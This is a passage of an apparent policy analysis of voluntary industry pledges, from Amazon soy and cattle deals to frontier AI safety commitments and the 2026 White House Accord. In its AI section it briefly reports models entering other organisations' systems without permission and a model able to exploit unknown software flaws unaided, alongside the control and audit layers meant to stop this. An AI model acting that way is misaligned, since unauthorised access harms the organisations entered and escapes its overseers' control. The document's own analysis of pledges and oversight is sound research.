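The share of JBS's suppliers that had cleared forest in the previous two years also fell, from 36% in 2009 to 4% in 2013. Part of that drop reflects the general decline in Amazon deforestation, so the researchers compared each ranch with itself over time and subtracted changes that affected all ranches in a given year. Before the agreements, recent clearing did not affect whether JBS bought from a ranch, but by 2013 it roughly halved the probability of a purchase.

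The study separately tested whether this led ranchers to clear less forest. Among ranches that still had forest to clear, it compared those that sold to JBS only before the agreements with those that sold to JBS only afterwards.

| Ranches that sold to JBS | Share of forest cleared, 2006–2008 | Share of forest cleared, 2010–2012 | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only before the agreements | 15.7% | 4.5% | −11.2 |
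| Only after the agreements | 19.3% | 2.4% | −16.9 |

Clearing fell by about 5.6 points more among the new suppliers. But JBS was choosing its suppliers partly by whether they had cleared forest. If it replaced ranches that were still clearing with ranches that had stopped for other reasons, the table would look much the same even if no rancher had changed plans. So Gibbs and colleagues said only that ranchers "may have responded" by clearing less. The agreements changed what JBS bought, but this comparison can't show how much forest they saved.

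### How cattle from cleared land still reach the slaughterhouse

Cattle are harder to monitor than soy because a soy crop stays in a field that satellites can observe, while a cow may live on several ranches. Some ranches breed calves, others raise them, and others fatten the adults for slaughter. The meatpackers checked only the last ranch, which sold to them directly. Both agreements mention the earlier ranches, known as indirect suppliers, but the companies had done very little about them by the time of the study.

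Ranchers can easily evade the agreements. They can raise cattle on newly cleared pasture, then move them to a registered property with no recent clearing and sell them from there. Middlemen can do the same with animals from many farms. Ranchers told researchers that the practice was common and accepted, and noted that the agreements did not prohibit it. A common view was that "the cows are not embargoed, only the land." Ranchers could also skip the transfer and sell to a nearby slaughterhouse with no monitoring. Two-thirds of the federally inspected slaughterhouses in the region had signed one of the agreements, but only JBS, Marfrig and Minerva had set up systems to check for deforestation.

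The review *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* described the same problem across the Brazilian Amazon. Direct suppliers had reduced deforestation, but laundering was widespread and the commitments had done little to reduce overall rates.

### What happened to the forest around the slaughterhouses

Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017), in *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage*, studied the whole area around a slaughterhouse instead of only its suppliers. They used differences in when the agreements reached parts of Mato Grosso and Pará, which arose partly because the signatories bought more slaughterhouses between 2007 and 2015. When a signatory takes over a plant, the nearby ranches come under the agreement, but their land and climate stay the same. This gives a better comparison than comparing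 ranches JBS had picked with ranches it had not.

Alix-Garcia and Gibbs found no average effect on forest cover around the signatories' slaughterhouses by the end of 2014, and they blamed leakage. Their result is consistent with the purchasing records from Pará if ranchers moved their clearing or their cattle out of the buyers' sight. But the study covers only the first five years, when monitoring was new.

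In a preliminary paper, Moffette and Gibbs are more pessimistic. They argue that the agreements pushed cattle production into areas where soy had expanded, which increased competition for land and led to more deforestation. If they are right, the agreements did harm in some places, but a preliminary result deserves less confidence than the published studies.

Levy and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023. They measured each municipality's exposure to the agreements by the share of its slaughterhouses that belonged to committed companies. This method covered far more ranches than the study of four JBS plants, but gave only a rough idea of who sold to whom. According to Stigler and colleagues' summary of the work, the commitments helped reduce deforestation, but their direct effect was limited and would probably have been larger if more companies had joined. Levy and colleagues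 concluded that wider implementation could halve deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon.

That figure is a projection of what a much broader system could do, so it doesn't contradict the finding of no average effect by 2014. It also assumes that companies would enforce the rules where they have not yet done so. Brazil already has some of the information they would need, because it records cattle movements between farms for animal health purposes. Gibbs and colleagues recommended publishing those records so that buyers could check where an animal had lived before it reached the last ranch.

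## Why did some pledges hold while others lapsed?

Palm oil companies kept their deforestation pledges with no detectable effect on forests, while the soy traders abandoned a pact that had saved some forest. Whether a pledge lasted is therefore a separate question from whether it worked. The table compares eight antibiotic and forest pledges on six conditions that might explain these results. The cost entries are rough judgements because nobody has measured cost the same way across these industries.

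| Pledge | Coverage | Cost of compliance | Who measures | How soon a breach shows | Penalty | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic research (2016) | 85 companies at the start | High: new antibiotics lose money | Industry alliance; outside foundation | Unclear, because the promise is vague | A poor grade | Few governments created the rewards companies wanted | Projects at large companies fell 35% from 2021 to 2026 |
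| Antibiotic factory waste (2016) | Alliance members make about a third of antibiotics by sales | Moderate | Companies; auditors at certified sites | At the next audit or survey | A poor grade or no certificate | No global limits; official guidance from 2024 | Limits agreed on time; effect on resistance unknown |
| American "no antibiotics ever" chicken | Several large chains and producers | High when supply is short or birds fall ill | Companies; government approves labels | At once, if a company changes its label | Loss of the label; lawsuits over false claims | Weaker rule: 2017 ban on growth promotion | Tyson and Chick-fil-A moved to a looser standard |
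| British farm antibiotic targets (2017) | Most of each industry | Low at first, then rising | Industries report use; government publishes sales | Within about a year | Public criticism | Compulsory sales reporting | Sales fell 56% from 2014 to 2025, mostly before the targets |
| Global forest goals for 2020 | Many members, but a small share of most markets | Never divided among members | Outside groups, mainly from company documents | At the deadline, up to ten years later | Public criticism | EU law, whose duties for companies have not yet begun | Missed |
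| Amazon soy (2006) | About 90% of Amazon soy | Low for most farmers | Joint working group, using government satellite maps | Within about a year | Traders refuse the farm's soy | Federal policy behind it; later, state tax laws against it | 35% less deforestation on soy-suitable land by 2016; ended in 2026 |
| Indonesian palm oil (from 2013) | Most refining capacity | Low while new planting is unprofitable | Companies, campaigners and researchers | Slowly, where fruit is hard to trace | Buyers suspend the supplier | Mixed | High compliance, no detectable added effect; joint pledge dissolved in 2016 |
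| Amazon cattle (2009) | Two-thirds of inspected slaughterhouses, but few monitored | Low, because evasion is easy | Companies, using government maps | Quickly for the last ranch, rarely for earlier ones | Buyers refuse the ranch's cattle | Binding settlements with prosecutors | JBS changed its suppliers; no average effect on forest by 2014 |

### Free riders, monitors and clubs

Suppose all the large soy traders refuse beans from newly cleared land, and their European customers drop a threatened boycott. A trader that secretly buys these beans still avoids the boycott and has more farms to buy from than its rivals. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that such free-riding stops many groups from acting together even when every member would gain. He made an exception for "privileged groups", in which some members have so much at stake that they will act even if others contribute little.

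*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, applies this idea to industries. The companies that would suffer most from damage to their industry's reputation are likely to take the lead, as they did in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The soy traders fit this pattern, since a few multinationals handled much of the crop and had the most to lose from a boycott.

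Free-riding is not inevitable. *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom's revised Nobel lecture (2009), cites large studies of forests and of irrigation systems in Nepal as evidence that governments do not always protect shared resources better than the users do. Ostrom also looked for features that long-lasting arrangements had in common, and a summary table, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, lists several. Monitors check both the resource and its users, and they answer at least partly to the users. People who break a rule face graduated sanctions based on how serious the offence is. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them, and the benefits are in proportion to the costs.

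The soy pact did well on monitoring because its working group checked both the land and the traders' purchases. It did worse on the other principles. Traders, government agencies and environmental organisations ran the group, while the farmers bore much of the cost. The sanction was also not graduated, so a farmer who planted soy on 26 newly cleared hectares lost the same buyers as one who planted it on 2,600.

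Potoski and Prakash compare a voluntary programme to a club. Members follow the rules and in return share a reputation that outsiders cannot claim. A member that ignores the rules damages that reputation for everyone, so the club needs outside audits, public disclosure or sanctions. Stricter rules make membership mean more but deter companies from joining. A larger club is better known, but if everybody belongs, customers can't use membership to pick out the better companies. Nash found in *Government Clubs* that among programmes run by government agencies, those offering the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members.

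The organisers of a club may also weaken its standard once customers trust the name. Some bodies make this difficult. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, changes a standard only if two-thirds of the members who helped develop it and three-quarters of all voting members agree.

Governments can support a pledge without passing a law. Lambin, Gibbs and colleagues (2018), in *The role of supply-chain initiatives in reducing deforestation*, list the threat of stronger regulation among the ways to encourage an industry to regulate itself. A company that expects a law if the pledge fails has a reason to keep its promise and to press its competitors to do the same. Inspectors can also help. In the American 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals, Potoski and Prakash report, inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms, although the government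 had promised no special treatment. But an industry may use a pledge to persuade the public that no law is needed, in which case its members only have to look good until the threat of regulation passes.

### How long can a breach stay hidden?

A repeated game, in which companies face the same choice period after period, shows how temptation, detection and punishment fit together. Economists use the same reasoning for cartels. In *Triggering Inspections*, an article on cartels, the condition is that an agreement can last if its members find it more profitable to keep it than to break it. The example needs five quantities:

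- R is what a company earns in each period while everyone keeps the pledge.
- T is what it earns in each period by secretly cheating, which is more than R.
- k is the number of periods before the others find out.
- P is what every company earns in each period after that, because the pledge then collapses.
- d is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit a period from now.

A company that always keeps the pledge earns R in every period, which is worth

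R + dR + d²R + … = R ÷ (1 − d)

A company that cheats earns T for k periods and P for ever after, which is worth

[T × (1 − d^k) + P × d^k] ÷ (1 − d)

Keeping the pledge is at least as profitable if

d^k ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

If R is 10, T is 13, P is 6 and d is 0.9, the right-hand side is 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.429. Since 0.9⁸ is about 0.430 and 0.9⁹ is about 0.387, the pledge survives a detection delay of up to eight periods, though only narrowly at eight. Keeping the pledge is worth a total of 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100.

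| Periods before discovery | Total value of cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 79.0 |
| 4 | 84.1 |
| 8 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 102.9 |

Suppose a new law makes the pledge more expensive to keep, and R falls to 8. Keeping it is then worth only 80, so a company will cheat unless the others can catch it within three periods. Before the law, the limit was eight periods, and it has shrunk even though the monitors are no slower.

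If the law lowers R below P, no amount of monitoring can keep the pledge in place. When R is 5, keeping the pledge is worth 50 and having no pledge is worth 60, so even a company that would never cheat in secret prefers to leave openly.

Something like this happened to the soy pact. The traders left after membership began to threaten their tax benefits in Mato Grosso, though the pact's monitoring had not broken down. Before they left, a source quoted in The Star predicted that "most companies will choose not to lose the tax incentives". Nobody outside the companies knows what the pact was worth to them in goodwill from European customers, so we can only infer from their departure that it was worth less than the tax benefits.

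The example is too simple in several ways. Its law reduces profits only for companies that keep the pledge, but a tax penalty on members would also hit a secret cheater, which is still officially a member. If T also falls by 2, to 11, the limit is four periods instead of three. The result also depends on how patient companies are. With the original profits, lowering the discount factor to 0.8 reduces the limit from eight periods to three. A company that fears bankruptcy values future profits less, so it has much less reason to protect a shared reputation.

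The model also assumes that everyone recognises a breach once it comes to light. Members could argue indefinitely about whether anyone had broken a promise as vague as the drug companies' research clause. And the punishment is implausibly harsh, because the honest members would have to give up their own gains to punish one cheat. They would lose less by expelling or fining the offender.

Ostrom reports that allowing laboratory participants to communicate reduced overharvesting and raised their joint earnings, although standard theory predicts that promises nobody can enforce will have no effect. A meeting of company executives may therefore do more good than the theory implies, but executives, unlike the participants, must answer to shareholders.

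The model predicts whether a pledge will last, but its most important omission is whether the pledge helps preserve forests or the effectiveness of antibiotics. If a pledge requires nothing that companies weren't already doing, cheating brings no extra profit, so T equals R. The right-hand side of the condition is then zero, and the pledge survives however slow the monitors are.

### What reviews of forest pledges recommend

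Lambin and colleagues argue that broad goals achieve little until companies turn them into purchasing rules. By 2016 only 20–25% of the Consumer Goods Forum members with sustainability commitments had a measurable, dated plan on deforestation and procedures to enforce it.

Companies can enforce a purchasing rule through certification or exclusion. Certification requires each farm to prove that it meets a standard, so farms join gradually, and those that already comply tend to join first. In Indonesia, certification reduced forest clearing on certified palm oil plantations, but these were the plantations with the least forest left. Under exclusion, companies can buy from any farm until someone finds a breach, so the rule can start at once and cover a whole industry.

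Lambin and colleagues found that immediate, industry-wide exclusion had changed how suppliers used their land, often in combination with better government enforcement. In Chile's timber industry, for example, environmental groups campaigned until retailers demanded an end to deforestation, and the three largest forestry companies agreed to stop replacing native forest with plantations. Deforestation on their land then fell significantly compared with other forestry properties. Exclusion can therefore work outside Brazil and in a different industry.

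Garrett, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Criteria for effective zero-deforestation commitments*, identified eleven features that should make a commitment more effective:

- The promise rules out all clearing instead of letting new planting offset it, defines forest broadly, and covers every threatened region and every commodity linked to deforestation (four criteria).
- The company starts immediately, has a working system for checking compliance, and takes responsibility for its suppliers' suppliers (three criteria).
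- The suppliers are in places with reliable forest maps, supportive laws and finance, and rapid conversion of forest to farmland (three criteria).
- The companies making such promises have a large combined share of the world market (one criterion).

Garrett and colleagues then looked at 250 influential companies, of which 52 had a zero-deforestation commitment in 2016. Forty-four percent of these commitments allowed new planting to offset clearing. Among commitments that covered all of a company's commodities, only 3% relied on an exclusion scheme such as the soy moratorium. They concluded that many companies had favoured commitments that required little change to their practices.

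The eleven criteria are based mainly on reasoning about what ought to work, as the paper acknowledges. They also concern a pledge's effect and barely address how long it will last. The soy moratorium met many of the criteria, and Garrett and colleagues described the politics of the Brazilian Amazon as supportive of such pledges. But Mato Grosso passed its law against the moratorium about six years after their paper appeared online.

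### What kept pledges alive

Of the six conditions in the table, cost comes closest to predicting which promises companies keep. Companies retreated from antibiotic research and "no antibiotics ever" chicken, which were expensive. They continued with cleaner factories, and with forest-free palm oil while clearing forest was unprofitable. The soy traders stayed in their agreement for almost 20 years and left when membership became costly.

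British livestock farming is a partial exception, because its industries have kept setting targets even though further cuts are harder to make. But they can adjust those targets every few years, and the pig industry's new one is barely below the level it had already reached in 2022. A pledge whose members can reset its targets may last longer than a rigid one but require less of them. The global forest goals failed with little consequence for their members, because no member was responsible for a specific share of the work.

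Who bears the cost of a pledge also affects whether it holds. The soy traders made the promise, but farmers lost the chance to sell crops from newly cleared land. The farmers had not joined the pact and so could not withdraw from it, but they looked for other ways to end it. According to Reuters, the Mato Grosso growers' association Aprosoja-MT had pressed the companies for years. Under Ostrom's principles, this arrangement was weak because the farmers bore the cost but had little say in the rules and received no payment for keeping forest.

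Another of Ostrom's principles is that governments leave users free to make their own rules. But competition authorities treated both of the joint forest pacts with high coverage, on soy and palm oil, as possible cartels. The accusation had some basis, because an agreement among competitors to refuse certain suppliers works much as a cartel does. The palm oil companies dissolved their joint pledge but kept their individual ones, which suggests that separate promises are harder to challenge. High coverage may therefore make a joint pledge both more effective and less secure.

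Support from one part of a government may not be enough to sustain a pledge. The Star reported that Brazil's federal government argued in court against the Mato Grosso law. The Supreme Court later upheld the pact, but it also upheld the state's power to deny tax benefits to the pact's members. Angela Barbarulo, Greenpeace Brazil's legal coordinator, told Sá Pessoa that there was "an apparent contradiction" in recognising the pact's environmental importance while validating laws that could weaken it.

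In Indonesia, compliance with forest pledges was high even though the law did not support them. Garrett and colleagues describe the country's rules as hostile to such pledges, since a recent law required palm oil companies to develop all the available land in their plantations. A company might therefore have to break either the law or its pledge. Dermawan, Hospes and Termeer (2022), in *Between zero-deforestation and zero-tolerance from the state*, also note that the government did not always welcome the commitments. Compliance may have been high because other government policies and low palm oil prices also discouraged clearing.

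Penalties explain less than one might expect, partly because most of them fall on suppliers rather than on the companies that pledged. Soy traders, palm oil buyers and meatpackers punish a supplier by refusing to buy from it, but this does not stop the buyers from leaving the pledge. Penalties for false claims do not stop a company from leaving either. A court could order Tyson to stop advertising its chicken as raised without antibiotics, but Tyson remained free to choose a looser label. Customers and investors can punish a company for leaving, and Potoski and Prakash note that they may do so even if they never rewarded it for joining. Singling out one company is harder when several large ones leave together, as the soy traders did.

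### What made pledges effective

A pledge can have an effect only if companies or their suppliers would otherwise have done more harm. Palm oil pledges in Indonesia had little clearing to prevent in 2018–2020, when prices were low and little accessible forest remained. In the Amazon, soy farmers were still clearing forest in 2006, so a pledge could reduce the damage.

The pledges that change companies' behavior most also tend to cost them the most, which makes those pledges harder to sustain. Garrett and colleagues note that companies are more likely to make a commitment when it costs little compared with the damage refusing would do to their reputation. The soy pact largely avoided this problem because farmers had to change their plans but could still expand onto land that was already cleared. A drug company that promises to develop an antibiotic has no equally profitable way to keep its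 promise.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that a pledge will work, and share of the world market can be a misleading measure of coverage. Garrett and colleagues cite estimates that companies with some kind of deforestation policy handled 65% of the world's palm oil in 2017 but only 11% of its soy. Yet researchers have found an effect on deforestation for Amazon soy and not for Indonesian palm oil. The soy traders' share of the local market mattered more, because farmers in most Amazon municipalities had few other buyers. Worldwide coverage matters for leakage, since a buyer on another continent can undo a local success.

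Monitoring is the best-supported explanation for why some pledges held, because researchers could compare places covered by the same pact. The soy moratorium had a detectable effect only where the working group monitored farms or the government had registered them. The record of the cattle agreements, which left indirect suppliers unchecked, also supports this explanation.

Monitoring alone did not keep large companies in antibiotic research. The Access to Medicine Foundation published the number of projects at each large company it assessed, but the companies still retreated. Publishing a bad result helps only if somebody is willing and able to penalize the company for it.

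Supportive laws, such as Brazil's in the Amazon, can make a pledge work better, but they also make the pledge's own effect harder to isolate. Garrett and colleagues describe a related dilemma in which companies can keep a promise most easily where public enforcement is good, but may be able to make a bigger difference where it is weak.

### How little eight cases can prove

Six conditions, each present or absent, can occur in 64 combinations, but the table has only eight pledges, so chance could easily produce a convincing pattern. If someone filled in the six conditions for each pledge by tossing coins, at least one condition would match the results in seven or more of the eight cases about 19% of the time. The real risk of a chance match is higher, because researchers and campaigners already knew the results when they began looking for explanations.

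The cases are also not a random sample. People study the pledges that became famous because they seemed to work or failed publicly, so a pledge that twenty small companies made and forgot would never be included. The cases are not fully independent either. Cargill signed both the soy moratorium and the joint palm oil pledge, and many of the forest pledges use rules taken from one another.

The Amazon soy pact also had concentrated buyers, good maps, cheap alternative land and a government cracking down on illegal clearing, all at the same time, so its success cannot show which of these were essential. The comparison of monitored and unmonitored places partly solves that problem. The 2024 meta-analysis of 23 programmes by Flankova, Tashman and colleagues gives some independent support, since it found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules achieved more.

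The evidence on why some pledges last is weaker. It comes largely from two joint pacts that public authorities turned against and a handful of promises that became expensive, and none has a comparison group. A better study would start with every joint pledge that a set of industries made in a given year, record each one's cost, monitoring and legal position at the outset, and follow them all for a decade.

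## What have frontier AI companies promised, and how much have they done?

Frontier AI companies have done best at promises that only require publishing a document. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, 12 had published a safety framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. But outside reviewers found that four leading developers had since weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. The newest joint pledge, the White House Accord, has its first deadlines on 31 December 2026, so nobody can yet judge whether the companies have kept it.

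### The 2023 commitments to the White House

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to start immediately and continue until regulations covered the same issues, but the White House set up no system to check whether they did.

The July version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. A company whose next model only matched GPT-4 could therefore have argued that the commitments did not apply to it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

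The White House had not arranged for anyone to check whether companies kept their eight commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024.

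On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, at 83%, and Apple the fewest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model outside the developer's control. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators.

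A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they were doing. A company might protect its model weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories develop few models of their own. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

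High scores can also be misleading. Every company got credit for reporting what its models can do, which companies normally advertise anyway. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce them. Without the four indicators on this commitment, the overall average would fall to about 47%. Meta got credit for protecting children because it had joined a partnership against child abuse, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

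Vague wording made the scoring harder. The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest, nearly a quarter, by discussion. The same vagueness makes it easy for a company to claim it has kept its word.

The score also doesn't show whether companies acted because of the pledge. A signatory that met 24 of the 30 indicators would score 80%, even if it had already met 20 of them before the pledge. Wang and colleagues scored each company once and scored no companies outside the pledge, so their data can't show whether signatories improved more than other companies did.

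The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. The researchers suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six highest scorers were all from that group and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 37%, so signing early did not guarantee a good score. The leading developers may have done well because they had more staff and money for safety work.

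### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France the following February. The UK and South Korean governments added more signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Four companies joined the original 16, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

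The table shows the position in December 2025, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
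| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The same 12 companies had published frameworks by March 2025, though xAI's was still a draft. At most 60% of the eventual signatories therefore met the deadline, and none of the other eight published a framework during the rest of 2025. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had still not published one when reviewers collected evidence in June 2026.

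The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, used a stricter count and got a lower figure. Nine days after the deadline, it found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and six companies an F.

By that test, only six of the 16 companies (38%) had complied. Meta and xAI show why the two counts differ. Both are on METR's list of companies with a framework, but The Midas Project judged that neither had met every part of the promise. It also found that risk thresholds were vague across the industry, even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. Vague thresholds make it very hard to check whether companies are keeping the more important Seoul promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed those thresholds.

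The pledge probably caused some companies to publish, since several frameworks came out in the week of the deadline. But Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and other developers had also begun publishing voluntarily. The promise to publish required little new from these companies.

### How companies rewrote their promises to pause

Each company writes its own framework and can change it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The second version came thirteen months after the first. Five of the nine date from 2026, starting with version 3.0 in February.

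Frequent revision can make sense when the technology changes this fast, and some revisions have strengthened the frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Meta's describes in more detail how the company identifies risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, reports both changes in its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

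According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. It traced Anthropic's retreat to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and urged the company to reverse the change. One complaint from reviewers was that the companies had treated their own limits as a "moving goalpost".

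Some of the companies justified the change by pointing to competitors. This is the commons problem again, with the added danger that a less careful company may build the model anyway. Together, these are a serious argument against promising to stop even if competitors continue.

What competitors might do is a weaker reason for a company to drop a promise it made jointly with them than one it made alone. The Seoul signatories all agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and the text made no exception for what others might do.

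In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. None of the companies offered to pause first, and the Future of Life Institute noted that their offers depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

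Conditional promises can work if someone can tell each company what the others are doing. The soy traders had a working group that did this every year. The AI proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so until someone settles those points, every company can sincerely support a pause while continuing to develop AI.

It is hard to say whether the revisions broke the Seoul commitments, because each company sets its own thresholds and can raise one while still keeping to the letter of its promise. Britain's pig farmers can also keep meeting targets that they reset themselves, but their targets are numerical, so outsiders can compare each new target with the old one.

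Companies have also held back some models. Anthropic initially restricted access to Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. That probably cost the company sales, and it is the sort of caution the Seoul commitments were meant to produce. But a company might do the same because it fears lawsuits, public anger or government action. Government action was a real possibility. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds.

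### What outside reviewers found in 2026

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table shows their grades alongside earlier results from METR and from Wang and colleagues.

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Seoul framework by December 2025 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 |
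|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No | F | F |

Five of the seven Seoul signatories in the table had published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories had. The pledge may have made a difference, but two companies are a very small comparison group. Both non-signatories are also Chinese, and the one Chinese signatory in the table has no framework either, so national rules and habits could explain the gap just as well.

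The grades also show that a published framework can mean little. The experts gave xAI's framework a D, only slightly above the D- they gave two companies that had published none. They found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing a model. They had a similar but milder concern about OpenAI, whose leadership can override its internal safety advisory group, and about Google DeepMind, where it was unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

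These grades measure how safe the companies' practices are, not whether the companies kept their promises. A company could do everything it pledged and still get a D because the pledge was too weak. The judges also had strong views before they began grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several panel members share its concerns.

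Some companies may also have received lower grades because they did not answer the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, and they took the bottom four places. Companies with poor practices may prefer not to answer, or the experts may have been unable to credit work they knew nothing about. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls.

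Even so, anyone can check the institute's complaint about the promises to pause by comparing the old and new versions of a framework, without relying on the grades.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

Before the Accord, the US government had tried another voluntary scheme. A June 2026 executive order let developers submit their most advanced models for national security checks up to a month before release (Fortune, 2026). The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company has followed it.

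The Accord followed on 29 September. By then Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. All three companies had published safety frameworks, but these did not prevent the failures. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

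The six signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
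3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

This design resembles financial auditing and goes further than the 2023 commitments, which had no checking system. But the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the reported terms do not require anyone to publish the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells such assessments and could profit from stricter rules about who may do them. The question is still fair, because a lenient auditor would let a company meet the third commitment without learning much about its controls.

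The Accord has no penalty for breaking it. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the White House event that day, also praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the Accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, which gives the companies some reason to take them seriously.

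The government has at least continued to meet the companies. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it commissioned a study of AI risks and asked one of its members to set up a system for reporting incidents. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan lists:

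| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Partly: a company can announce a team without giving it staff or authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes the standards |
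| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of directors to check that the company is following the Accord | Only if the company reports the meeting, and a company that misses the date can say it aimed to meet it |

(The last column is a judgement based on the wording, not part of the agreement.)

Most of these steps are cheap for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so compliance in January will probably be weak evidence of whether the Accord works. Its effect will probably vary by company. Anthropic's framework already included a commitment to outside audits, so hiring an auditor may change little there. In July, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute urged Google DeepMind to establish independent audits and Meta to create a way to audit its framework. It also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If xAI forms a capable one by the end of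 December, it will be reasonable to credit the Accord. That would be better evidence than anyone has for the 2023 commitments, because this time outsiders recorded what the companies were doing beforehand.

### Which promises have become law

California and New York have made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

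New York's legislature at first went further, passing the RAISE Act with mandatory safety duties and penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Hochul then replaced much of the bill with wording close to California's, according to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, which relies partly on unnamed sources. The final version requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and caps penalties at $3 million.

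Both states therefore focused on what companies must disclose and left them considerable freedom to decide how much risk to accept. A law requiring companies to publish a framework would force a signatory like Inflection AI to do so, if it were large enough to be covered. The law would do much less about a company that publishes a framework with weak thresholds.

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. According to the blogger thezvi in *The Week in AI Governance*, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere were among the companies that committed to signing the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

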